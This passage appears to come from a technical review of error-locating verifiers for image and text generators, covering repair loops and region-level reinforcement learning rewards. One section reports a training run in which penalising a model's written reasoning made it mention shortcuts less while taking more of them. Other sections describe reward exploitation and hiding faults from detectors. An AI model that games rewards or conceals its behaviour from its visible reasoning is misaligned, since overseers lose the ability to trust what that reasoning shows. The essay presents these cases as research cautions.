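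These figures are partly circular, because the same detector selected the areas to fix and checked the results. Faults that it missed never enter the count, and its false alarms count as successes once they disappear. Suppose an image has four real faults, and the detector finds two of them and adds two false alarms. The editor then repairs one real fault and redraws both falsely flagged areas, after which the detector reports only the other real fault it had found. The count has fallen from four to one, a reduction of 75%, but the image still has three of its four faults.

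The detector raises false alarms often enough for this to matter. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the detector may repeatedly react to certain places, such as hands and faces, and the totals can't rule this out.

The version with only the prompt received no feedback from the detector, yet the number of boxes still fell by 30.7%, so most of the reduction probably comes from simply having GPT-Image-1.5 redraw the picture. SDG feedback adds about seven percentage points, and the circularity could account for some of those. The blind comparison by people is better evidence because the annotators' judgements didn't depend on the detector.

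Heatmap feedback led to a smaller reduction than no feedback. One possible reason is that ImageDoctor's heatmaps tend to highlight hands and faces even when nothing is wrong with them, which would direct the editor to the wrong places. ImageDoctor may have learned this from its training data, RichHF-18K. Liang and colleagues, who created the dataset, noticed that their annotators marked hands and faces more often than necessary, but considered the problem minor after giving the annotators frequent feedback.

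### Redrawing marked regions with Muse

Liang and colleagues had already used heatmaps for repair in 2023, with Google's image generator Muse. Their method had four steps:

1. Their model predicts a heatmap of artefacts.
2. A program keeps the areas above a threshold and enlarges them slightly to form a mask.
3. Muse redraws the area inside the mask several times, guided by the original prompt. This is called inpainting.
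4. The model scores the results for plausibility, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final image.

Muse receives only the prompt and the area to redraw, not a description of the fault. This may be enough to fix a warped porch on a house, because a new attempt will often look better. It is less useful for a mismatch that Muse is likely to repeat, such as an object it can't draw.

Liang and colleagues present their results as examples, including a baseball decorated with the Parthenon and a brick house with a large porch. The repaired images look better, but they don't report how often the method improved an image or made it worse. The same model chose both the area to redraw and the winning image, so even a high average score from that model would have been circular evidence that the method works.

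They did measure a second use of the model, improving Muse itself. Muse drew eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the best of the eight was used to train Muse further if its plausibility score was high enough. Six people then compared images from the old and new versions for 100 other prompts. They preferred the new version 51.8% of the time and the old one 16.8% of the time, and saw little difference in the remaining 31.3%. This is a clear improvement, but it came from scores for whole images, not the heatmaps, so it isn't evidence that locating errors helps.

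### Changes outside the box

Unlike most instruction-based editing, inpainting uses a mask to limit where the image can change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the lack of such a limit a major weakness of M1-TTS, because the editor may change unrelated parts of the image, sometimes for the worse, even when M1 gives an accurate box and a correct instruction. They explain that few editing models have been trained to follow instructions tied to a region.

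*PaintBench* (2026) measures these extra changes by comparing the number of pixels an editor changes with the number it needed to change, ignoring small differences in colour. For the largest regions (about 6% of the image or more), editors changed one to eight times the necessary area. For the smallest (less than about 0.1%), they changed 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area. At 0.1% of the image, a thousandfold excess covers practically the whole picture. Recent models such as GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 showed the same pattern.

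This is a problem for correcting small artefacts such as the ballerina's malformed hand. Even if a verifier locates the hand perfectly, the editor might also alter the face, the background and the lettering on a sign.

Repeated rounds can make the damage worse. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of spoiling something that was right, and the verifier never notices. After ten edits, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. False alarms also cause unnecessary edits. *What Stays in the Picture?* (2026) includes a case in which an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B verifier rejected an image even though its objects were in the correct left-to-right order, which triggered a needless retry. As with text, such mistakes do more harm when the generator's first attempts are usually right.

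*Crafter* (2026), a system that draws scientific figures, saves the best version so far and returns to it whenever a round of corrections makes the figure worse. It also replaces the growing list of written corrections with a single updated specification, because successive instructions such as "enlarge the title" and "reduce white space" can conflict. Returning to an earlier version helps only if the verifier can tell that the new one is worse.

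Another approach is to improve the editor. *SR-Edit* (2026) adds a correction process that protects the area outside the intended edit. The similarity of that area to the original, measured by SSIM (1 means identical), rose from 0.87 to 0.94 with Qwen-Image-Edit and from 0.76 to 0.86 with the older InstructPix2Pix. With Qwen-Image-Edit, the images also matched the requested change slightly better, so the gain didn't come simply from making smaller edits.

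*VibeEdit* (2026) instead trains the editor itself to preserve what it wasn't asked to change. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each edited image, such as whether the background stayed the same and whether any unrelated object moved or changed colour, and the answers contribute to the reward. A reward for preservation alone would favour an editor that changes nothing. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues trained RePlan's planner with a preservation reward multiplied by a reward for making the requested change.

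## Training generators with penalties on the faulty part

Reinforcement learning can correct the generator itself, but when each output gets a single score, much of the reward and penalty is applied to the wrong parts of the output.

Suppose a generator draws two posters from the same prompt, and a verifier scores the title and subtitle of each from 0 to 1.

| Poster | Title | Subtitle | Average |
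|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

GRPO turns scores into *advantages*, which set how strongly training favours or discourages an output. The two averages have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. Training then makes everything in A more likely, including its bad subtitle, and everything in B less likely, including its good one. The posters' averages differ by only 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation gives that gap the same effect as a large one.

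When the posters are compared line by line, A still gets +1 for its title and B still gets −1. But the subtitle scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the signs reverse for the subtitle, with A getting −1 and B getting +1. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of images to argue for judging each piece of text separately.

### Rewards for sentences and reasoning steps

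Researchers tried this with text first. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that uses several reward models. For long answers to questions, one model scored phrases for irrelevance or repetition, one scored each sentence for factual errors, and one scored the whole answer for completeness. The generator received each reward at the end of the phrase, sentence or answer it applied to.

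The generator penalized on the faulty parts of its answers made fewer errors than one trained on people's overall preferences, but the two kinds of reward also came from different human feedback. A second experiment, on toxic language, was better controlled because the same automatic scorer supplied both rewards. One generator got a score for its whole text, and the other for how much each new sentence raised or lowered the toxicity. The generator scored on each sentence produced less toxic text.

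For mathematics, the natural unit is the reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, including a version that scores each step with a process reward model. This version normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each word the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If the five steps of the jar problem had normalised scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.4 and −0.2, their advantages would be −1.1, −1.6, −2.1, −0.6 and −0.2. The bad subtraction in step 3 gets the largest penalty, but the two correct steps before it get larger penalties than the two after it. Other solutions in the group may begin with the same correct steps and succeed, which would offset the penalties on those steps. The step version still did better than the version with one reward per answer.

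A year later, DeepSeek gave up step rewards for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It gave three reasons in the R1 paper (2025). First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, they are hard to check, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, the generator learns to exploit a learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in training to justify the extra computing.

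Later work at least partly addresses each of these objections. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) trains a scorer only on whether final answers are correct, then derives a reward for every token from it. This removes the need to define or label steps. The scorer also continues to be trained alongside the generator, which makes it harder to exploit.

*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes much of the exploitation to adding up step scores. A solution with five steps that each score 0.9 totals 4.5, and a sixth step that merely restates the problem can raise that to 5.4. The paper instead bases credit on the lowest score among the remaining steps, which padding can't raise. Its best results came from combining step scores with checks of the final answer on a small share of the problems.

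*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a generator without a step scorer. It adds feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message, to the generator's input and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the attempt. The method treats words that become much less probable as the ones to change. This gives each word its own training signal, but it depends on the generator's ability to interpret the feedback.

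### Penalties on regions of an image

A verifier can locate objects in an image without using their locations to decide which parts to reward or penalise. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses object detectors to check the number, colour and position of objects. Its count score is exp(−|n − n*|), where n is the number of objects found and n* the number requested, so an image of three cats on a sofa scores 0.37 if the prompt asked for two. The system combines its checks into one score for the whole image, so the sofa and the background get the same penalty as the extra cat.

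*ImageDoctor* introduced DenseFlow-GRPO to give each location its own reward. It builds on Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that adds randomness to each step of image generation. The randomness gives every step a probability, which training can raise or lower. For location (h, w), the reward is

R<sub>D</sub>(h, w) = R + R<sub>P</sub>(h, w)

R is the score for the whole image, and R<sub>P</sub> is a reward for that location based on ImageDoctor's heatmaps. The method then compares the same location across all the images in the group:

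A(h, w) = (R<sub>D</sub>(h, w) − mean) / standard deviation

*ImageDoctor* reports tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. The original generator scored 0.818 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of human preference. Training on ImageDoctor's whole-image scores raised this to 1.029, and adding the heatmaps raised it to 1.100, so about three quarters of the gain came from the whole-image scores. The paper's headline figure of a 10% improvement over single-score rewards matches the comparison with training on a different reward model, PickScore, which reached 1.002. The improvement over training on ImageDoctor's whole-image scores alone is 7%.

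Zhang, Yu and colleagues dispute that DenseFlow-GRPO gives each location its own advantage in practice. According to them, its public training code computes one advantage A for the whole image and uses the heatmap H only as a mask. The training loss is then proportional to

−A × ρ × (1 − H(h, w))

where ρ is the probability of a generation step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that drew the image.

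Masking works well for images that score above their group's average. If H is 0.9 on a malformed hand and 0 elsewhere, an above-average image with A = +1 gets a weight of only +0.1 on the hand, so training barely reinforces it. But in a below-average image with A = −1, the hand gets −0.1 and the correct parts get −1, so training penalizes the faulty part least.

This contradicts the formulas in the *ImageDoctor* paper, which compare rewards location by location. Public code can differ from the code behind published results, so the discrepancy doesn't show which version produced the figures above.

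### Penalties that depend on type and importance

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own method, BoxFlow-GRPO, uses the boxes and importance scores from their SDG detector. Let W<sub>art</sub>(h, w) be the importance of the most serious artefact whose box covers a location, divided by 100, or 0 if there is none. W<sub>mis</sub> is the same for mismatches with the prompt. With σ as the standard deviation of the whole-image rewards in the group, the reward at that location is

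R<sub>D</sub>(h, w) = R − 0.5σW<sub>art</sub>(h, w) − 0.05σW<sub>mis</sub>(h, w)

The method then normalises the rewards at each location across eight images, as in the DenseFlow formula. Boxes for mismatches are about ten times larger on average, so their penalty is ten times smaller to keep them from dominating.

In the picture of the ballerina who should have been upside down, the wrong pose has an importance of 95 and her raised hand has an importance of 22. The pose lowers the reward by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048σ throughout its box. The hand lies inside that box and adds 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11σ, so the total penalty on the hand is about 0.16σ.

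These penalties are usually too small to make a positive advantage negative. The largest possible penalty is 0.55σ, for a location with both an artefact and a mismatch of importance 100. In a group of eight, any image that scores at least half a standard deviation above average still gets a positive advantage everywhere. BoxFlow-GRPO weakens the reinforcement of bad regions in good images but often doesn't reverse it, unlike the line-by-line comparison of the posters.

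Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps, using a general reward model, UnifiedReward-2.0, to compute R. They evaluated the trained model on DrawBench with five automatic measures, including the probability a forensic detector assigns to an image being real. The average relative change across the five measures was +2.4%, compared with −1.0% for DenseFlow-GRPO. On Qwen-Image, after 1,200 steps, the average was +1.1% for their method and −5.1% for DenseFlow-GRPO.

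Two thirds of FLUX.1-dev's average gain comes from realism, which rose by 8.1%. The choice of penalties may also have raised the average. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried three penalty settings for mismatches on the same evaluation prompts, and the two lower-scoring settings gave average gains of 0.7% and 1.3%. They had a reason based on box sizes for preferring the best setting, but its result is still the highest of three on those prompts.

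### Scores that rise while images look less real

Realism matters here because ordinary training reduced it. The table shows relative changes from the original generators. The "other measures" column averages the four measures other than realism.

| Training method | Realism, FLUX.1-dev | Realism, Qwen-Image | Other measures, Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, UnifiedReward-2.0 | −29.4% | −23.0% | +4.2% |
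| DenseFlow-GRPO, ImageDoctor | −5.7% | −15.2% | −2.6% |
| BoxFlow-GRPO, UnifiedReward-2.0 and SDG | +8.1% | +3.0% | +0.6% |

Training Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO raised its score on HPSv3, a measure of human preference, by 16.1% but lowered its realism by 23%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that images drifted towards an illustrated or anime style. This is reward exploitation, because the generator learned to use a style that the reward model scored highly, whether or not the prompt called for it.

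BoxFlow-GRPO avoided the drift, but penalizing the faulty part may not be the whole reason. It also changed Qwen-Image much less overall, which left less opportunity for drift. Comparing the methods at equal HPSv3 gains would help separate the two explanations.

The penalties also signal to the generator that an image has faults, which UnifiedReward-2.0 might have missed. Spreading the same total penalty evenly over each image would show how much the locations contribute, but none of the reported comparisons does this. DenseFlow-GRPO's results show that using locations doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, although if Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran its public code, they tested the mask, not the published formula.

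### Comparing the same words across images

DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO compare the same location in different images, but the images may show different things there. A corner that contains a subtitle in one poster may be empty sky in another. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each requested piece of text with the same text in other images, wherever it appears.

Their verifier, TextDART, is a vision-language model that outlines each piece of text, transcribes it and marks malformed characters. It doesn't see the prompt. Ordinary text-recognition software often reads a deformed letter as the letter it should have been, so a generator can get full marks for broken lettering. TextDART's score for one piece of text is

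r = (1 − w)s + wd

Here s measures how closely the transcription matches the requested words, d falls as the share of malformed characters rises, and w sets their relative weight. Missing text scores 0.

The training method, SCANNER, normalises these scores separately for each requested text. It then divides the resulting advantage equally among the image patches that contain the text, so a small caption counts as much as a large headline. It also penalises malformed text that nobody requested.

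Regional credit has a weakness at the start of generation, when the picture is mostly noise and the text has no settled position. SCANNER therefore moves gradually from a score for all the text in the image to the regional scores:

A = ωA<sub>global</sub> + (1 − ω)A<sub>regional</sub>

The weight ω falls from 1 at the noisiest steps to 0 at the least noisy. Poster A has a global advantage of +1 and a regional advantage of −1 for its subtitle. Leaving aside the adjustment for size, the subtitle's patches get an advantage of +1 in the first steps, 0 when ω is 0.5, and −1 in the last steps. Training therefore favours the early choices that led to the better poster overall and discourages the late ones that spoiled the subtitle.

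The three methods also differ in how they limit each update. GRPO caps the effect of an update once the probability of an output has changed by a set amount. DenseFlow-GRPO applies this cap to the whole image, so one bad region can stop training on an unrelated good one. BoxFlow-GRPO applies it to each location, so training can stop for one part of a letter and continue for another. SCANNER uses one cap for each piece of text, and in Hu and colleagues' tests this gave a higher final reward than the other two approaches.

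Hu and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen-Image with TextDART's judgements, assigning credit differently in each. Edit distance counts the character changes needed to correct the text, so lower is better. Word accuracy is the share of words that are correct.

| Credit assignment | Edit distance, English | Edit distance, Chinese | Word accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.54 | 13.06 | 0.844 |
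| One score for all the text | 18.82 | 10.48 | 0.846 |
| Average of the regional scores | 19.41 | 11.43 | 0.867 |
| Regional credit only | 17.26 | 9.43 | 0.857 |
| SCANNER, global then regional | 13.44 | 8.56 | 0.878 |

This is stronger evidence for located credit than the BoxFlow results, because the same verifier judged the images throughout. The third and last rows both use the regional scores, but the third averages them into one reward for the image, as in the poster example. Keeping the scores separate and adding the schedule reduced the English edit distance by almost a third. Regional credit alone helped less, and it did worse than the averaged reward on English word accuracy. Much of SCANNER's advantage therefore depends on when it applies the regional penalties.

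The largest gain is less reliable. On prompts that didn't ask for text, the quality score for any lettering that appeared rose from 0.252 to 0.496. But TextDART supplied both these scores and the training rewards. The scores also excluded images without text, so a generator could improve its score by adding text only when the lettering was easy. The results in the table come from other benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues report that people also preferred SCANNER's images.

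### How much verifier error training tolerates

A penalty meant for a faulty part of an output can fall on a part that has no fault. BoxFlow-GRPO used the version of the SDG detector with the higher false-alarm rate, so many of its penalties probably fell on regions without faults.

Training can still work when many of the verifier's results are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. They randomly selected groups of attempts and reversed every test result in those groups. With accurate tests, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this by less than one percentage point, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so the true loss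 could be larger. Reversing 30% lowered the average by two points, and performance dropped sharply at 40%.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. At p = 0.5, the right and wrong signals cancel out.

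Errors that affect only some members of a group are more harmful, because they change which attempt looks best. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.864 for reversing individual programs and 0.854 for reversing individual test results. Most of these comparisons used only a few runs. A false box on one part of one image is more like an individual error than a group error, so the 20% figure is probably too optimistic for located penalties. Plesner and colleagues also ran a smaller test on multiple-choice science questions, but in all their experiments the reward applied to the whole output.

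Consistent errors can be worse still, because the generator can learn to exploit them. When a 30-billion-parameter language model judged outputs during training by predicting test results instead of running the tests, the trained model scored 0.871 on tests of held-out problems. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's scores kept rising. This fits exploitation, although the judge scored training problems rather than held-out ones. A detector that repeatedly flags normal hands as faulty would make the same kind of consistent error, and the generator could reduce its penalties by putting hands in pockets or outside the frame.

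### When a penalty hides the error

Even an accurate verifier can lead training astray if it detects only a sign of the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

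According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

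If the features in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Penalizing a marked passage is riskier when the passage is only evidence of a fault than when it is the fault itself. A misspelt word on a poster is the fault itself, so a generator that stops producing it has improved. The sentence "I'll write code that only passes these tests" is evidence of a fault in the program, and a generator can learn to omit the sentence and still write the bad code.

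Penalising a wrong subtraction in a reasoning step may teach the model to subtract correctly, because the error carries into the answer. But the model might also learn to leave doubtful steps out of the text, since it doesn't have to write down everything it computes. Phan and colleagues found that models often recovered from an inserted error without any visible correction. Checking the final answer catches an omitted faulty step only when the answer is wrong.

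It is safer to penalise the faulty program or answer directly and leave the reasoning out of the reward, so that a verifier can still use the reasoning to find errors. For images, the equivalent precaution is to have people count the remaining faults after training, including missing or hidden hands, since the detector's count could fall because the generator draws better or because it hides more of what it draws badly.

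## Whether one verifier works for many generators

A verifier built for one generator may still find errors in the outputs of others, but its feedback won't necessarily help those generators produce better outputs. For example, if an image editor can't draw hands, a verifier that correctly marks every malformed hand won't help it fix them. Most evidence on finding errors comes from text, while most evidence on improving generators comes from images.

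### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge the answers of all 15. They measured the *true-positive rate*, the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and the *true-negative rate*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A verifier that accepts 95 of 100 right answers and rejects 68 of 100 wrong ones has rates of 0.95 and 0.68. It accepts 95 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so about 75% of the answers it accepts are right.

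The true-positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators, but the true-negative rate fell sharply as generators got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. At the 17% rate, the verifier in the example would let through 83 wrong answers instead of 32, and only 53% of the answers it accepted would be right. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so harder problems don't explain the drop.

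Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators make more coherent mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, while a weak one is more likely to contradict itself. When GPT-4.1-mini checked the wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, it found fewer in those from stronger generators. These models are now old, but two Qwen3 verifiers that reasoned at length before judging showed the same pattern.

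The study scored only the verifiers' verdicts, not whether they located the errors. Coherent mistakes are probably also harder to locate than contradictions, which are visible at a particular line. If a solution overlooks a case, every line in it may still be valid.

A lower true-negative rate also makes repair riskier. Assume, as in the earlier made-up example, that a repair fixes a wrong answer half the time and breaks a right one 30% of the time. With a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a true-negative rate of 0.68, repair raises accuracy if the generator is right less than about 96% of the time. If the true-negative rate falls to 0.17, that threshold drops to 85%, which a strong generator is more likely to exceed.

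### Verifiers trained on older generators

The verifiers in that study were general models following a prompt. Training a verifier on particular generators could add another problem, because the verifier may learn patterns specific to their outputs. To test this, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from four weaker, mostly older models, such as Gemma-2-9B, and evaluated them on answers from five stronger ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same generator and had to choose the right one.

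All nine judges (three models, each trained in three ways) were trained on weaker generators' answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems, and all did worse on stronger generators' answers. Those answers may be harder to judge, so a second set of judges was trained on them and both sets were compared on the same test. The second set always did better, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and that difference is due to which generators' answers the judges were trained on.

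By contrast, judges trained on the stronger generators did about as well on the weaker generators' answers as judges trained on those answers. It therefore makes sense to train a verifier for several generators on the newest ones. Training a new judge from scratch isn't always necessary, since for two of the three models, training the old judge further on new answers worked nearly as well.

### Errors that differ between image generators

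A verifier can also be accurate on one generator and much less accurate on another of similar quality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with counting in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. They asked Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev for pictures with a set number of chairs, traffic lights, clover leaflets and four other things, and people checked the results. Five vision-language models then judged 2,280 of the images, each under four conditions, with or without examples and with or without the option to reject an image as uncountable.

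People scored Qwen-Image 25.4 percentage points higher than FLUX.2-dev. All 20 combinations of verifier model and method underestimated this difference, by between 7.5 and 25 points. One Gemma verifier rated the two generators almost equally, but its overall score was still within three points of the human score because its errors on one generator cancelled out its errors on the other.

Across 20 combinations and seven kinds of object, the verifier reversed the human ranking of the two generators in 11 of 140 comparisons. Li and colleagues also found a reversal when they added a third generator, Z-Image. People put it ahead of FLUX.2-dev by 4.7 points, but a small Qwen verifier put it behind by 3.1 to 6.4 points with all four methods.

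Traffic lights caused many of the errors. FLUX.2-dev often put several signal heads on one pole, and people judged only 15.6% of its traffic-light images fit for counting, compared with 87.8% of Qwen-Image's. Many verifiers counted the malformed lights and passed the images. One verifier that was allowed to reject images still scored FLUX.2-dev's traffic lights 77 points too high. Without the traffic lights, Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev swap places in both the human and verifier rankings, so the reversal depends heavily on this one kind of object.

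In a repair loop, such a verifier would accept many of the malformed traffic lights and never send them to the editor. If the same verifier then scored the results, FLUX.2-dev would appear to need little repair. Larger models don't solve the problem either. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets correctly in only 60% of the usable clover images, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57%.

### Locating errors from unfamiliar generators

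Few studies test a verifier on a generator excluded from its training and also measure how accurately it locates errors. The strongest positive result is from Obeso and colleagues, whose probes transferred well between language models, although the test supplied the phrases to be scored.

Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, which contains math solutions by a version of GPT-4. The model could also locate the first error in some solutions by Qwen and Llama models. How much accuracy it lost on these is unknown, because there is no comparable score on new GPT-4 solutions.

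The image studies leave a larger gap. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their SDG detector on images from older generators but didn't score its boxes. A proper test would be to train a detector on images from three of their four generators, score its boxes on images from the fourth, and repeat until each generator has been held out once. Their dataset already has about 7,500 annotated images from each generator, so this would need no new annotation.

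### One verifier, two generators

In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a verifier's feedback improves a generator whose images it wasn't trained on. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B as the verifier on 1,530 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used it on images from the much stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The verifier lists the changes an image needs, such as adding two handbags or putting a keyboard above a zebra, and a fixed template turns the list into an instruction for an image editor. The verifier names objects and their positions but doesn't draw bounding boxes.

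The images and the editor stayed the same, and only the source of the instructions varied. As a reference, Agarwal and colleagues compiled "oracle" instructions from the errors that the GenEval benchmark recorded. GenEval uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. A repair in the table is an image that failed before editing and passed afterwards.

| Source of instructions | SD 1.5, score | SD 1.5, repairs of 1,324 failures | SD 3.5, score | SD 3.5, repairs of 644 failures |
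|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 42.2 | – | 72.0 | – |
| Untrained verifier | 50.9 | 226 | 74.1 | 59 |
| Trained verifier | 59.4 | 420 | 76.0 | 109 |
| Oracle | 64.3 | 512 | 81.2 | 209 |

The training transferred to Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the trained verifier's instructions repaired almost twice as many images as the untrained one's but also spoiled more correct images (16 compared with 11).

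The size of the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less certain, because GenEval's detector supplied both the training labels and the final scores. One person checked a sample of repairs without knowing which method produced them, and confirmed 60% of the repairs made with the trained verifier and 80% of those made with the untrained one. After adjusting for these rates, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the trained verifier's advantage over all images was 3.4 points instead of 9.0. The smaller gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is more trustworthy, because the checker confirmed 58 of 60 repairs in a separate sample from that model.

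The trained verifier sent 89% of the faulty Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for editing, compared with 53% for the untrained one, so its better results come from better verdicts as well as from naming the right object.

Another comparison in *LEDGE* comes closer to holding the verdict fixed. Agarwal and colleagues gave the editor every image with a generic request to make it match the prompt. The editor repaired 246 of the 1,324 faulty images this way, slightly more than with the untrained verifier, and 512 with the oracle instructions. It attempted practically every faulty image in both cases, so the difference comes from telling it what to change. The oracle instructions include the kind of change and the number of objects as well as the location.

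### Gains across studies

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to guide three image generators without training it for any of them. Gemini wrote an editing instruction after each attempt, and could also return to the previous image or start again. In the control, each generator made the same number of separate images, and the same Gemini model picked the best. The gains over this control come from the feedback and the editing together, since the verifier was the same in both cases.

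The table below lists this study with the others that used a verifier to repair images or train image generators. Each study's generators appear from lowest to highest control score, except in BoxFlow-GRPO, whose scores don't give a single ranking. Points are out of 100. Gains are comparable only within a row because the benchmarks differ.

| Study | Generators | Control | Gain over control | Does it isolate location? |
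|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5; 3.5 Large | Same loop, untrained verifier | 8.5; 1.9 points | No, verdicts improved too |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, M1-TTS | Qwen-Image; GPT-Image-1.5 | Same loop, untrained verifier | 6.1; 1.3 points | No, verdicts improved too |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, OmniVerifier-TTS | Qwen-Image; GPT-Image-1 | Same loop, untrained verifier | 3.6; 2.8 points | No, it used no boxes |
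| Jaiswal and colleagues | Qwen-Image; GPT-Image-1; Nano Banana | Best of as many separate images | 16.9; 10.6; 8.3 points | No, it used no boxes |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, BoxFlow-GRPO | FLUX.1-dev; Qwen-Image | Generator before training | 2.4%; 1.1% | No, the penalties also reveal that faults exist |
| Hu and colleagues, SCANNER | Qwen-Image | Same verifier, one score for all text | English edit distance cut from 18.8 to 13.4 | Largely, but the timing of penalties changed too |
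| Liang and colleagues | Muse | Generator before training | People preferred the new version 51.8% of the time, the old one 16.8% | No, training used whole-image scores |

Every generator in the table improved, including several that had supplied none of the verifier's training images (Stable Diffusion 3.5, Muse, and both generators trained with BoxFlow-GRPO). This is reasonable evidence that a verifier's feedback can help more than one generator, but much weaker evidence that locating the errors contributes to the improvement. The only study that comes close to isolating the effect of location tested versions of a single generator, and no study with several generators compared the same verdicts with and without a location.

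### Why gains shrink on stronger generators

In each row with several generators, the gain was smaller on the later ones. This pattern is less certain than it looks because some of these studies varied more than the generator. Jaiswal and colleagues allowed 16 images per prompt for Qwen-Image but only 12 for the other two generators. BoxFlow-GRPO trained its two generators for different lengths of time, and the two image-repair studies led by Zhang changed the editor along with the generator.

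A stronger generator leaves fewer errors to fix, so some decline in the verifier's gains is inevitable. But the gains also shrink as a share of the possible improvement. The trained verifier in *LEDGE* closed 17% of the gap between the control's score and 100 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 7% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. M1-TTS closed 16% of the gap with Qwen-Image and 6% with GPT-Image-1.5.

The counts in *LEDGE* allow a rough breakdown of the causes. The trained verifier's repairs fell from 420 on the weaker generator to 109 on the stronger one, or 26% as many. That figure is the product of three changes:

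- **Fewer faulty images.** Their number fell from 1,324 to 644, a factor of 0.49.
- **Harder edits.** With oracle instructions, the editor repaired 38.7% of faulty images from the weaker generator and 32.5% from the stronger one, a factor of 0.84.
- **Worse instructions.** The verifier made 82% as many repairs as the oracle on the weaker generator and 52% as many on the stronger one, a factor of 0.64.

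The drop in the quality of the instructions seems to come from errors that are harder to diagnose, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found in text, rather than from poor transfer of what the verifier learned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The untrained verifier, which had no such training, declined by the same factor, from 44% of the oracle's repairs to 28%. The true decline is probably smaller, because the breakdown relies on GenEval's detector, which seems to have counted too many repairs on the weaker generator.

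The editor limited how many images could be repaired for both generators. Even with oracle instructions, it failed to repair 61% of the faulty images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. In 56% of the failures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weaker generator, an object that the editor should have added was still missing. A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, left almost the same share unrepaired.

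These editors received only words, so the results don't show how often an editor fails to use a box. M1-TTS did supply boxes, and RePlan, which edited Qwen-Image's pictures, is built to use them. GPT-Image-1.5 edited its own pictures. If it follows boxes less closely than RePlan does, that could explain some of its smaller gain, even if M1 located errors equally well in both sets of pictures.

### A decisive test

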